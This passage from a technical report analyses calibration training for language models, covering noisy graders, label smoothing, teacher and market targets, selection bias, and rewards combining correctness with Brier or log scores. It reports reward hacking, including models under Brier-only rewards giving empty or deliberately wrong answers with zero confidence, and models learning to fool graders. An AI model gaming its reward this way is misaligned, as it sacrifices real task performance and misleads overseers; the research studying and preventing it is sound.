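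*Catching One in Five* acknowledges a similar difficulty. A judge that flags one case in ten would imply that 29% to 56% of cases are defective. This range is only an illustration, because the calculation uses the share of defect types that the judge caught rather than the share of defective cases, and nobody had measured how often the judge flagged good cases.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when 1 − a − b is small. It also points out that reusing a judge's error rates for a new model assumes the rates don't depend on the model being judged. This assumption is questionable in reinforcement learning, since the model keeps changing and may learn to write answers that the grader wrongly passes. A trainer should probably remeasure the rates during the run.

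We can sometimes estimate the error rates without any human labels. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, use the correction to score human forecasters when the true outcome is unavailable, and prove that the corrected score is strictly proper. To find the error rates, they give each task to three people and count how often one, two and three of them report a 1. Suppose 60% of answers are right and three graders have a = 0.1 and b = 0.05. A single grader passes 61% of answers, two graders both pass 55%, and all three pass 51% (own arithmetic). These three percentages determine a, b and the share of right answers, provided we know whether more than half of the answers are right. Otherwise, they would also fit the case where all labels are reversed.

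The method assumes that the graders err independently, which is doubtful for language models that share training data. In the extreme case where three graders make exactly the same mistakes, all three percentages are 61%, and the method estimates that the graders are perfect and that 61% of the answers are right.

*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) applies the approach to crowds of forecasters, using their own predictions to construct a noisy outcome. *Replication Markets* (2020) tests it on predictions about whether scientific findings will replicate. It acknowledges that, without the true outcomes, it can't claim much about whether it identified the best forecasters.

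### When error rates depend on the answer

So far we have assumed that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on all answers, but real graders' error rates vary with the kind of answer. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that some language-model judges pass 35% to 67% of wrong answers that open with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". Rule-based graders often mark right answers wrong because their format is unusual.

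When error rates differ between groups of answers, correcting with the average rates can make some confidences worse. Suppose a = 0.2, and b is 0.05 for answers in the standard format but 0.45 for others. If an answer is right with probability 0.8, its optimum under raw labels is 0.80 in the standard format, where the errors happen to cancel, and 0.48 in the other format. If right answers are equally common in both formats, the average b is 0.25. Correcting with this average moves 0.48 only to 0.51 but moves 0.80 to 1.09, so the model would be trained to report 1 (own arithmetic). Measuring the rates separately for each format fixes this. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that the corrected loss still works when every case has its own error rates, and *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes similar corrections. However, the rates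 for each case are difficult to determine.

Cai and colleagues used the same error rates when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training on uncorrected rewards, and 31.2% after training with the corrected label as the reward. Training with a second correction, which needs only b, gave 31.9%. In a separate test with constant rates, underestimating the rates did little harm, but overestimating them reduced accuracy.

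These results are encouraging for accuracy but don't carry over to confidence. Learning better answers requires only the right ranking of rewards, and with constant error rates, right answers still get higher rewards on average than wrong ones. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change that ranking. Confidence depends on the level of the labels, so correcting it requires both a and b, and an underestimate leaves some of the distortion.

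GRPO usually normalizes rewards by subtracting the average reward of a group of answers and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Cai and colleagues show that this normalization cancels the correction completely when the reward is only the corrected label, so they don't normalize. The cancellation doesn't extend to a Brier term, because that term depends on c as well as the label (own derivation).

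### Label smoothing

Label smoothing deliberately replaces labels of 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme numbers. With smoothing strength ε, a yes/no label y becomes (1 − ε)y + ε/2. For ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05, and the optimal report falls from an honest 0.9 to 0.86. This has the same effect on the optimum as a grader with a = b = 0.05.

Smoothing can improve calibration in practice because, like focal loss, it counteracts the overconfidence of large networks. Rafael Müller, Simon Kornblith and Geoffrey Hinton reported this improvement in 2019. But smoothing moves the optimum away from the honest probability and adds to the bias of noisy labels. If the grader has error rates of 0.05, smoothing lowers the optimum for p = 0.9 from 0.86 to 0.82 (own arithmetic). A trainer can either leave smoothing out or convert the trained confidence c to (c − ε/2)/(1 − ε).

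### Majority votes

Trainers often replace several votes with the majority decision. Whether this helps depends on what the votes are about.

Suppose an answer is objectively right or wrong, and five graders check it and err independently. Each grader passes a wrong answer with probability a = 0.1 and fails a right one with probability b = 0.05. Taking the majority vote removes most of these errors. The majority passes fewer than 1% of wrong answers and fails about 0.1% of right ones, so the optimal confidence for p = 0.2 drops from 0.27 to 0.21.

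If the votes are instead several attempts at one question, taking the majority rounds the success rate to 0 or 1, which moves the optimal confidence. With five attempts that are each right with probability 0.7, the optimum is 0.84 (own arithmetic). This is the honest probability that most of the five attempts will succeed, not that a single attempt will.

Unlike label noise, the distortion from majority labels is hard to reverse after training, so the target should be the share of correct attempts from the start. Suppose half of the questions have p = 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and the model can't tell them apart. The honest confidence is 0.7, but the average majority label is 0.75, not the 0.84 it would be if every question had p = 0.7. Converting 0.75 back with the formula for a single p gives 0.64 (own arithmetic).

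### Probabilities from a teacher, a crowd or a market

A trainer can also use another forecaster's probabilities as targets. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher". For questions about future events, the target can be the average forecast of a crowd or the price on a prediction market. Like any other target, these probabilities must average to p over the cases that the model being trained cannot distinguish.

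A teacher that reports 0.95 confidence when it is right 80% of the time trains the student to be overconfident too. Training on the teacher's probabilities may still be worthwhile when outcomes are scarce. Aditya Menon and colleagues analyzed this trade-off statistically in 2021. Training on the true probabilities makes the student's loss less noisy, but a teacher that only approximates them also introduces bias.

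For example, suppose the true probability is p = 0.7 and the teacher reports 0.8, giving a squared error of 0.01. The average outcome of m similar answers has an expected squared error of 0.21/m, which is larger than 0.01 when m is 20 or less. Above m = 21 the average is the better target, and the best weight on the teacher shrinks towards zero as m grows (own arithmetic).

Crowd averages are often too cautious, even if every forecaster is honest and calibrated. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each sees an independent piece of evidence that raises the probability to 0.8. Together, the two pieces justify 0.94, but the average forecast is 0.8. A student that sees both pieces would learn 0.8, which is too low, though a student that sees neither would still learn the correct probability for what it knows.

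Market prices reflect more than probability. If a contract pays one dollar in a year if an event happens, and the interest rate is 5%, traders who think the event has a probability of 0.9 should pay only about 86 cents (own arithmetic). Bookmakers' odds include a profit margin, so the implied probabilities add up to more than 1.

For all these sources, the best precaution is to compare each source's past probabilities with what happened and recalibrate its targets before training. This works only if the comparison is also made within each group that the student can recognise. A teacher that reports 0.7 on both algebra and geometry may look calibrated overall when the true rates are 0.9 for algebra and 0.5 for geometry.

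### Answers that never reach the training set

Selection can bias the targets even when every label is correct. A common way to balance a training set is to keep one right and one wrong answer per question. For the blended target, with success rates from many attempts, the average is then

λp + (1 − λ)/2

With λ = 0.5, an honest 0.9 becomes 0.70 and an honest 0.2 becomes 0.35.

Success rates alone (λ = 1) are not quite immune, although the formula suggests they are. Questions whose attempts are all right or all wrong can't supply a pair, so they drop out. With ten attempts and p = 0.9, all ten succeed 35% of the time, and the average success rate in the remaining cases is 0.85 (own arithmetic).

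One remedy is to weight each kept right answer by s and each kept wrong answer by 1 − s. A question that the model always gets right then contributes one right answer with weight 1. The weighted average of the blended targets for each question is again s, and the mean of s is p.

Balancing by target value, as Wang and colleagues do, also shifts the average target. In the earlier question, right answers have the target 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. If targets of 0.8 are twice as common as targets of 0.3 in the whole pool, balancing halves the relative weight of the 0.8 targets, and the question's average target falls from 0.6 to 0.51 (own arithmetic). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that balancing departs from the conditions of their proof, and they report comparable calibration with and without it.

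Reasoning models sometimes reach a length limit before they finish, and a trainer may drop these truncated answers. Suppose six out of ten attempts are right, two are wrong and two are truncated. The success rate is 0.75 without the truncated attempts and 0.6 if they count as failures. For a confidence stated before the attempt, 0.6 is correct, because a truncated attempt doesn't give the user a right answer. For a confidence stated after the answer, the relevant average is 0.75, because truncated attempts end before the model states one. In both cases, the length limit in training should match the one users face, because otherwise the targets describe a different task.

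### Success rates from an older model

Trainers often measure success rates once, before training, but the model's accuracy then changes. Suppose the success rate on a question was 0.6 when measured and is now 0.8. Blending fresh outcomes with the old success rate at λ = 0.5 gives an average target of 0.70, so the model learns to be underconfident. A stored answer's label doesn't become outdated this way, because the answer remains right or wrong.

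Sampling new answers during training solves the problem. This takes little extra compute in reinforcement learning, where the model already produces a group of answers to each question. But repeated training on the same questions can raise the model's success rate on them above its rate on similar new questions. For example, a newly measured success rate of 0.95 is too high a confidence target if the model solves only 80% of similar new questions. Using separate questions for the confidence targets avoids this.

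The table summarises the examples, with λ = 0.5 where a blend is involved (own arithmetic).

| Departure | Honest probability | Shifted optimum | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader with a = 0.1 and b = 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.27 | Correct the labels, or convert the confidence |
| Grader with a = 0.2 and a high b (0.45) for an unusual format | 0.80 | 0.48 | Measure error rates for each format |
| Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | Leave it out, or convert the confidence |
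| Majority of five attempts | 0.70 | 0.84 | Use the share of right attempts |
| Overconfident teacher | 0.80 | 0.95 | Recalibrate the teacher against outcomes |
| Average of two forecasts, for a student that sees both forecasters' evidence | 0.94 | 0.80 | Combine the evidence, or train on outcomes |
| Market price with 5% interest | 0.90 | 0.86 | Adjust prices and compare them with past outcomes |
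| One right and one wrong answer per question | 0.90 | 0.70 | Weight right answers by s and wrong ones by 1 − s |
| Truncated attempts dropped, confidence written first | 0.60 | 0.75 | Count them as failures |
| Success rate from before training | 0.80 | 0.70 | Sample new answers during training |

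## Adding a confidence score to a reward for correct answers

If the Brier score is the whole reward, a model can get the maximum reward by answering wrong on purpose. The reward −(c − z)² is never higher than 0. A model reaches 0 by stating confidence 1 in an answer that is sure to be right, but any model can also reach 0 on any question by stating confidence 0 in an answer that is sure to be wrong.

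A nonsense answer with confidence 0 earns a reward of 0, and an honest attempt usually earns less. If the answer is right with probability p and the model reports c = p, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), or −0.24 for p = 0.6. Better reasoning that raises p to 0.7 improves this only to −0.21. Below p = 0.5, raising p lowers the expected reward, from −0.09 at p = 0.1 to −0.21 at p = 0.3 (own arithmetic).

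Models have learned to give wrong answers when the confidence score is the only reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, took a model that got 63% of its questions right and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model learned to write empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which gave it zero accuracy and a perfect Brier score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a smaller model on four datasets. Its accuracy was below 0.1% on every dataset, whether the reward was the Brier score alone or the log score alone.

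### Forecasts that influence their own outcomes

The philosopher Hilary Greaves described similar problems for human beliefs in 2013. In one of her cases, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of making it equals his credence that he will, so any credence x he adopts is accurate. His expected Brier penalty is x(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so the score gives him no reason to prefer a certain success to a certain fall. A model under a pure Brier reward faces the same curve, except that it sets its chance of success through its choice of answer rather than through its credence.

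In another case, Emily sees a child in front of her, and ten more children are in a summerhouse. Each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain the child is there (x = 1), each of the other ten comes out with probability 0.5, and her best expected penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain no child is there (x = 0), her penalty is 1 for that false belief and 0 for the other ten, because she can predict them perfectly. Emily gives up an obvious truth to make the other children predictable, much as the model gives up answering correctly to make its confidence perfect. Greaves concluded that no decision theory she considered matched our intuitions about rational belief in all such cases.

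Computer scientists call forecasts that change outcomes performative, a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. Suppose an analyst announces a probability c that a bank will fail, which frightens depositors and makes the true chance 0.1 + 0.6c. The only accurate announcement is 0.25, with an expected Brier score of 0.19. Announcing 0 is inaccurate, since the true chance is then 0.10, but it gives a better expected score of 0.10 because lower is better (own arithmetic). Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that proper scoring rules generally fail in this way. For yes/no events with bounded influence, they found rules that make the best-scoring report as close to accurate as desired.

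A language model that states its confidence after its answer has a simpler problem than the analyst. Once the answer is written, stating 0.9 instead of 0.6 does not change whether it is correct, so the best confidence for that answer is still p. The model can influence the outcome only through its choice of answer, and a trainer can counter that by rewarding correct answers.

### A correctness reward plus the Brier score

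Damani and colleagues add the two goals together in a method they call RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward, which Wang and colleagues also use, is

z − (c − z)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c². For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

When the stated confidence is honest, the expected reward is p², where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is 0.36 for an answer with p = 0.6, 0.49 for one with p = 0.7, and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer, so answers that are more likely to be correct always have a higher expected reward.

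Damani and colleagues state this as a theorem with two parts. First, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. Second, among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right.

Their proof covers any reward of the form z − wℓ(c, z), where ℓ is a scoring rule and w a positive weight. (They put the weight on correctness instead, which amounts to the same thing.) The honest confidence is optimal for every answer exactly when ℓ is proper. A better answer never earns less than a worse one exactly when

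w[ℓ(p, 1) − ℓ(p, 0)] ≤ 1 for every p from 0 to 1

The bracket is the extra loss for a right answer compared with a wrong one at the same confidence. It is positive at low confidence because a confidence such as 0.1 is further from the outcome when the answer is right. For the Brier score, the bracket is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so RLCR with w = 1 just meets the condition.

To test the method, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. Every question came with irrelevant paragraphs. A third of the questions also came with both of the needed paragraphs, a third with one, and a third with neither. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence. The table includes expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence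 and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The last two columns are averages over six datasets not used in training.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
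| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, though an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still poor. In a separate run on maths problems, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no change in accuracy. The second model did equally well on ECE on these problems and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. Results also varied between base models. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

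The written analysis improved calibration much less than the reward did. When the team prompted the correctness-trained model to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

### The largest safe weight

Tan and colleagues generalise the result to any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

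p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p)

If p rises slightly, the model becomes more likely to receive the reward f(p) and less likely to receive g(p). Its confidence also changes slightly, but this has no first-order effect on the expected reward because the honest confidence was already optimal. The expected reward therefore rises at the rate f(p) − g(p).

Under a proper reward, f, the reward for a right answer, never falls as confidence grows, and g, the reward for a wrong answer, never rises. The gap between them is therefore smallest at confidence 0, so it is enough to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at that confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that a proper reward never favors a worse answer over a better one if it passes this check, and sometimes does if it fails.

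With weight w on the Brier score, an answer given with confidence 0 earns 1 − w if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so w can be at most 1 if a correct answer should never earn less than a wrong one. When the model reports its true probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p − wp(1 − p). If w is greater than 1, this falls below zero as p rises from 0 and returns to zero at p = 1 − 1/w. For w = 2, an answer with p between 0 and 0.5 earns less on average than a deliberately wrong answer given with confidence 0.

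The log score fails the check for every positive weight, because a right answer with confidence 0 gets an infinite loss. At w = 1, answers with p below about 0.65 earn less on average than failing deliberately. The table shows expected rewards with honest confidence, calculated for this report.

| Chance p that the answer is right | Brier, w = 1/3 | Brier, w = 1 | Brier, w = 2 | Log, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
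| 0 (deliberate failure) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With a small weight w, the log score's problem affects only answers that are very unlikely to be correct. The expected reward falls as p rises only where p is below 1/(1 + e^(1/w)), which is 0.27 for w = 1 but 0.005 for w = 0.19. With w = 0.19, a trainer can then remove the problem by treating every confidence below 0.005 as 0.005.

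Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-3B. Their datasets included two collections of maths problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. The table gives percentage accuracy on questions they classed as easy or hard.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
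| Correctness only | 32 | 53 | 63 | 21 |
| Brier, w = 1 | 31 | 51 | 63 | 20 |
| Brier, w = 2 | 32 | 0 | 53 | 10 |
| Log, w = 1 | 27 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Log, w = 0.19 | 31 | 53 | 63 | 21 |

The safe rewards kept accuracy close to that of the correctness reward, but the unsafe ones often lowered it. With w = 2 on the modified HotpotQA, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory that a model will fail deliberately where its chances are low. On BigMath the same reward did not lower accuracy, even though the model solved only a third of the hard problems. A model can get a higher reward by failing deliberately when the reward is unsafe, but it still has to discover this during training.

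Damani and colleagues saw a similar result with the log score at w = 1. In an artificial task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also decline by writing an invalid option with confidence 0. Even good predictions are rarely right in this task, and the log-trained model declined almost every time. The Brier-trained model reached 34% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. But on HotpotQA, the log-trained model did not collapse and did only slightly worse than RLCR, reaching 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07.

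A reward that makes honest confidence optimal can still affect whether a model errs towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues designed some proper rewards that penalise underconfidence more than equally large overconfidence, and others that do the reverse. Models trained with the first kind tended to be more overconfident than models trained with the second, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many answers had an invalid format.

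### Rewarding only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score as the entire reward, which should encourage the model to fail deliberately. The method prevents this by splitting generation into two steps. The model first writes an answer, which training then treats as part of the question. Only the confidence that follows counts as the model's action, so the reward never reinforces a choice of answer. Training could still change the answers by accident, because the same parameters produce both, but it no longer rewards deliberate failure.

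The model writes a whole number from 0 to 10, which a program converts to a confidence between 0 and 1. To avoid infinite losses, the team counts 0 as 0.001 and 10 as 0.999, so the log loss is at most 6.9. The printed formula omits this clipping for wrong answers, but the accompanying description includes it.

On such a coarse scale, the best report depends slightly on the scoring rule. Under the clipped log score, writing 10 is better than writing 9 only if p is above 0.978, because the rule penalizes a wrong answer at 10 much more than one at 9. Under the Brier score, the threshold is 0.95, the midpoint. A model with p = 0.97 should write 9 under the log score and 10 under the Brier score (own arithmetic).

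Clipping the log score would not by itself keep a model from favoring answers that are sure to be wrong, because such an answer, given with confidence 0, still gets the best possible log score. If a trainer added a reward of 1 for correct answers and trained the answers on the combined reward, the weight on the clipped log score would have to be at most 0.145 to prevent this (own arithmetic).

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions from TriviaQA. ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A small classifier that read the model's internal activations had an equally low ECE but a lower AUROC, 0.82. On QAMPARI, where each question has several right answers, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08. Training on trivia also lowered ECE on medical exam questions from 0.45 to 0.11, but not on commonsense questions, where it was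 0.28 before training and 0.29 after.

Damani and colleagues tried the same idea with the Brier score. They started from their correctness-trained model and applied the reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62% and ECE was fairly good at 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers help each other. The trivia result shows that fixing the answer does not always prevent good discrimination.

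### Averaging over readers' thresholds

RLCR's reward is a sum of two terms, but like the Brier score, it can also be written as an average over readers with different thresholds θ. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an answer that the reader uses a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A discarded answer gets 2θ − 1 either way. Using an answer earns 2p − 1 on average, which is more than discarding it earns exactly when p is above θ.

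Now average over readers whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A right answer with confidence c earns 1 from every reader with θ below c, which contributes c to the average. The readers above c contribute the integral of 2θ − 1 from c to 1, which is c − c². The total is

2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

A wrong answer gets −c from the readers who use it and c − c² from the others. The total is −c², which is RLCR's reward for a wrong answer.

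Lower weights on the Brier score also correspond to groups of readers. For w = 1/3, half of the readers use every answer regardless of its confidence, and the thresholds of the other half are spread evenly. The average reward is then 1.5 × [z − (c − z)²/3] minus a constant. In general, the share of readers who use every answer is (1 − w)/(1 + w), which gives another way to understand the bound on w, since the share would have to be negative if w were greater than 1 (own derivation). A reader who chooses sensibly between using and discarding answers is never better off with worse ones, so failing deliberately cannot raise the average reward over such readers.

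Weighting the thresholds differently gives other safe rewards. Wu and colleagues also use the log score's weights, which are largest for thresholds near 0 and 1, but leave out the most extreme thresholds. The result is a correctness reward plus a clipped log score, with the largest weight on the log score that is safe for that amount of clipping (own derivation). Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is a weighted average over thresholds, plus a constant for right answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong ones.

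Training on one threshold at a time works less well. Wu and colleagues first put a random θ in each prompt and rewarded the model for answering only when its chance of being right was above θ. The model largely ignored θ and declined too often even at θ = 0, where it should always have answered. Damani and colleagues tested a fixed reward of 0.5 for declining, which teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above one half. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence was 0.31.

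Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems with the averaged rewards. They usually used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. With a reward for correctness, the critic's prediction at the end of an answer estimates the chance that the answer is right, so they also tested it as a source of confidence. The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The calibration error in the last column is a version of ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins.

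| Reward and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, written confidence | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Even thresholds (RLCR's reward), written confidence | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Extreme thresholds (log form), written confidence | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Correctness, critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

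The Brier reward made the written confidence much better calibrated, but the critic was better calibrated still and needed no change to the reward. The comparison with the log form is less informative because the team trained that version with GRPO, which was more stable for it. On easier competition problems, the Brier reward had the lower calibration error on one year's set (0.03 against 0.07), and the critic had the lower error on the next year's (0.04 against 0.08).

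Outside maths, the written confidence was better calibrated than the critic. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, its calibration error was 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the critic and 0.82 for the untrained model. Wu and colleagues say this rivals much larger models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 0.45. But the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means it was still badly overconfident.

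### Margins between right and wrong answers

The most serious evidence against the Brier term at full weight comes from models that search for information. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that web search made a small model more confident when it was wrong. Its average confidence on wrong answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, was 0.88 without search and 0.95 after reinforcement learning with search. They then tried several rewards to correct this. The table gives accuracy, with ECE in brackets.

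| Reward | 3B model, Natural Questions | 7B model, Natural Questions | 7B model, SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% (0.53) | 61.1% (0.36) | 40.7% (0.44) |
| Brier, w = 1 | 22.3% (0.09) | 65.2% (0.22) | 24.4% (0.05) |
| Brier, w = 1/3 | 44.5% (0.31) | 67.7% (0.28) | 40.5% (0.18) |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% (0.30) | 69.3% (0.24) | 40.9% (0.15) |

With w = 1, the smaller model lost almost half of its accuracy. The accuracy of a third model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 45.7% to 28.5% on Natural Questions. The low ECEs in that row are therefore less impressive, since a model can easily be calibrated on questions it consistently gets wrong.

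Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, but at w = 1 deliberate failure earns no more than an honest attempt. The behavior more likely arises because failing earns only slightly less. For an answer given with confidence c, being right earns 1 − w + 2wc more than being wrong. At c = 0.05, that difference is 0.1 when w = 1 and 0.7 when w = 1/3.

An overconfident model that writes 0.95 on answers with p = 0.2 has an expected reward of −0.52 at w = 1. Honest confidence would raise this to 0.04, and giving up with confidence 0 would raise it to 0. Almost all of the gain comes from lowering the confidence, after which there is little incentive to attempt a correct answer. With w = 1/3, an honest attempt earns 0.15 more than giving up (own arithmetic).

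One of Tan and colleagues' safe rewards gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. When confidence is honest and p is small, its expected value is about p²/2, half that of RLCR's reward. On the easy DeepMath questions, accuracy was 33% with this reward, compared with 51% for RLCR's reward and 53% for the correctness reward.

However, Tan and colleagues saw no collapse with the Brier score at w = 1 on a model of the same size and family as the search study's 3B model, and Damani and colleagues saw none with a larger model. The search task is noisier than theirs and takes several steps. Both teams also turned off GRPO's division of rewards by the group's standard deviation, which may matter. None of the three studies isolates the cause, so a weight of 1 seems safe in theory but risky in practice when a model starts out overconfident and often wrong.

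Xuan and colleagues propose a margin-separated reward, which pays

1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²) for a right answer and −β₂c² for a wrong one

A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever the confidence. Deliberate failure therefore never pays. Whether honesty pays depends on the two constants, which the paper requires only to be positive. The confidence affects the reward only through a Brier score that counts β₁ times for right answers and β₂ times for wrong ones. Like all weights that depend on the outcome, these multiply the odds of a right answer, here by β₁/β₂, so the best confidence is

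β₁p/(β₁p + β₂(1 − p))

The reward is therefore proper only when the constants are equal (own derivation).

When both constants equal β, the reward becomes

(1 + β)z − β(c − z)²

Apart from scale, this is a correctness reward that gives the Brier score a weight of w = β/(1 + β), which is always below 1. With β = 1/2, it is 1.5 times the reward with w = 1/3 in the table. The margin-separated reward did slightly better than the w = 1/3 reward on most measures, but with equal constants the difference could come only from the weight, the scale or chance. A trainer who wants a margin can choose w below 1 and be sure that the reward is proper.

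### When a less accurate method earns more

The theorem compares answers whose probabilities of being right are known, but a model often has to choose a method before it knows how likely the resulting answer is to be right. Suppose one method always produces answers with p = 0.6, while another produces answers with p = 0.9 half of the time and p = 0.2 the other half, for an average accuracy of 0.55. If the model can tell the second method's two kinds of answer apart, RLCR gives an average reward of 0.36 for the first method and (0.81 + 0.04)/2 = 0.425 for the second (own arithmetic).

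The second method gets a higher reward because its confidence scores are more useful. Readers with evenly spread thresholds are better off with it, since most of them can use the convincing answers and discard the doubtful ones. A reader who has to act on every answer would be better off with the first method.

The weight w determines how much accuracy a model should give up for more informative confidence. In this example, the second method gets a higher reward only if w is above 0.43, so a weight of 1/3 would favour the more accurate method. A lower weight also reduces the penalty for misreporting, w(c − p)², relative to the reward for correctness, so the model may learn honest confidence more slowly.

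## Training a language model to write down its confidence

Training can produce the wrong number even when the target has the right average. The proofs about targets treat confidence as a quantity that training can adjust smoothly, but a language model writes "0.73" as text. It computes a probability for every possible next token, a small piece of text, and usually draws one at random. Training changes those probabilities, so the model learns a distribution over numbers, and the user sees one number drawn from it.

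### What a model learns by imitating numbers

Supervised fine-tuning normally minimises token cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the text in the training example. This is the log score, so it is strictly proper, but it scores the model's forecast of which text comes next. On the question with 6 right answers out of 10, a model that can't distinguish the answers therefore learns to write "0.80" 60% of the time and "0.30" otherwise. It doesn't learn to write the honest 0.60, because no example for this question contains it. The loss also doesn't depend on how close a wrong number is to the one in the example, so if the example has "0.80", moving probability from "0.10" to "0.79" doesn't lower the loss.

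To find what this spread costs, let C be the number the model draws. The draw uses only what the model has read, so once we fix that information, C is independent of the outcome z. Writing C − z as (C − p) − (z − p) and squaring it gives a cross term that averages to zero, which leaves

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (mean of C − p)² + variance of C

When a model's stated confidence averages to the true probability p, the bias term in its expected Brier score is zero, but the variance of its answers still adds to the score. Suppose p = 0.5 and a model imitates its training targets perfectly but sees only the question. Trained on single outcomes (λ = 0), it writes 1 half of the time and 0 the other half. The variance is 0.25 and the expected Brier score is 0.50, the same as claiming certainty every time. With λ = 0.5 and n = 50, the targets have about a quarter of that variance, and the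 score is about 0.32. Writing 0.5 every time scores 0.25 (own arithmetic).

If the model always writes its most probable number instead of drawing one at random, the variance disappears, but the number can still differ from the mean. In the example with 0.80 and 0.30, the model would always write 0.80, which scores 0.28, compared with 0.30 for random draws and 0.24 for the honest 0.60. A program with access to the model's probabilities can do better by averaging the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities, which gives the honest 0.60.

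Imitation also changes the case for blended targets when the model has read its answer. With a loss on the number itself, single outcomes make the response-level probability optimal, and any weight on the success rate adds bias. With imitation, the noise in single outcomes also adds error. The table uses the earlier question, where careful attempts are right 90% of the time and shaky ones 30%, with n = 50 (own arithmetic).

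| What the imitator learns from | Irreducible part | Cost of a wrong mean | Variance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single outcomes, λ = 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Blend, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Success rates, λ = 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Honest response-level number | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

Here the blend scores better than either of its components. This seems a better argument for the blend than the proof that it keeps the question-level optimum, because that proof doesn't cover a loss on tokens. Still, all three imitators are far from the honest score, which leaves open whether a different loss can remove the variance altogether.

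### Scoring every number the model might write

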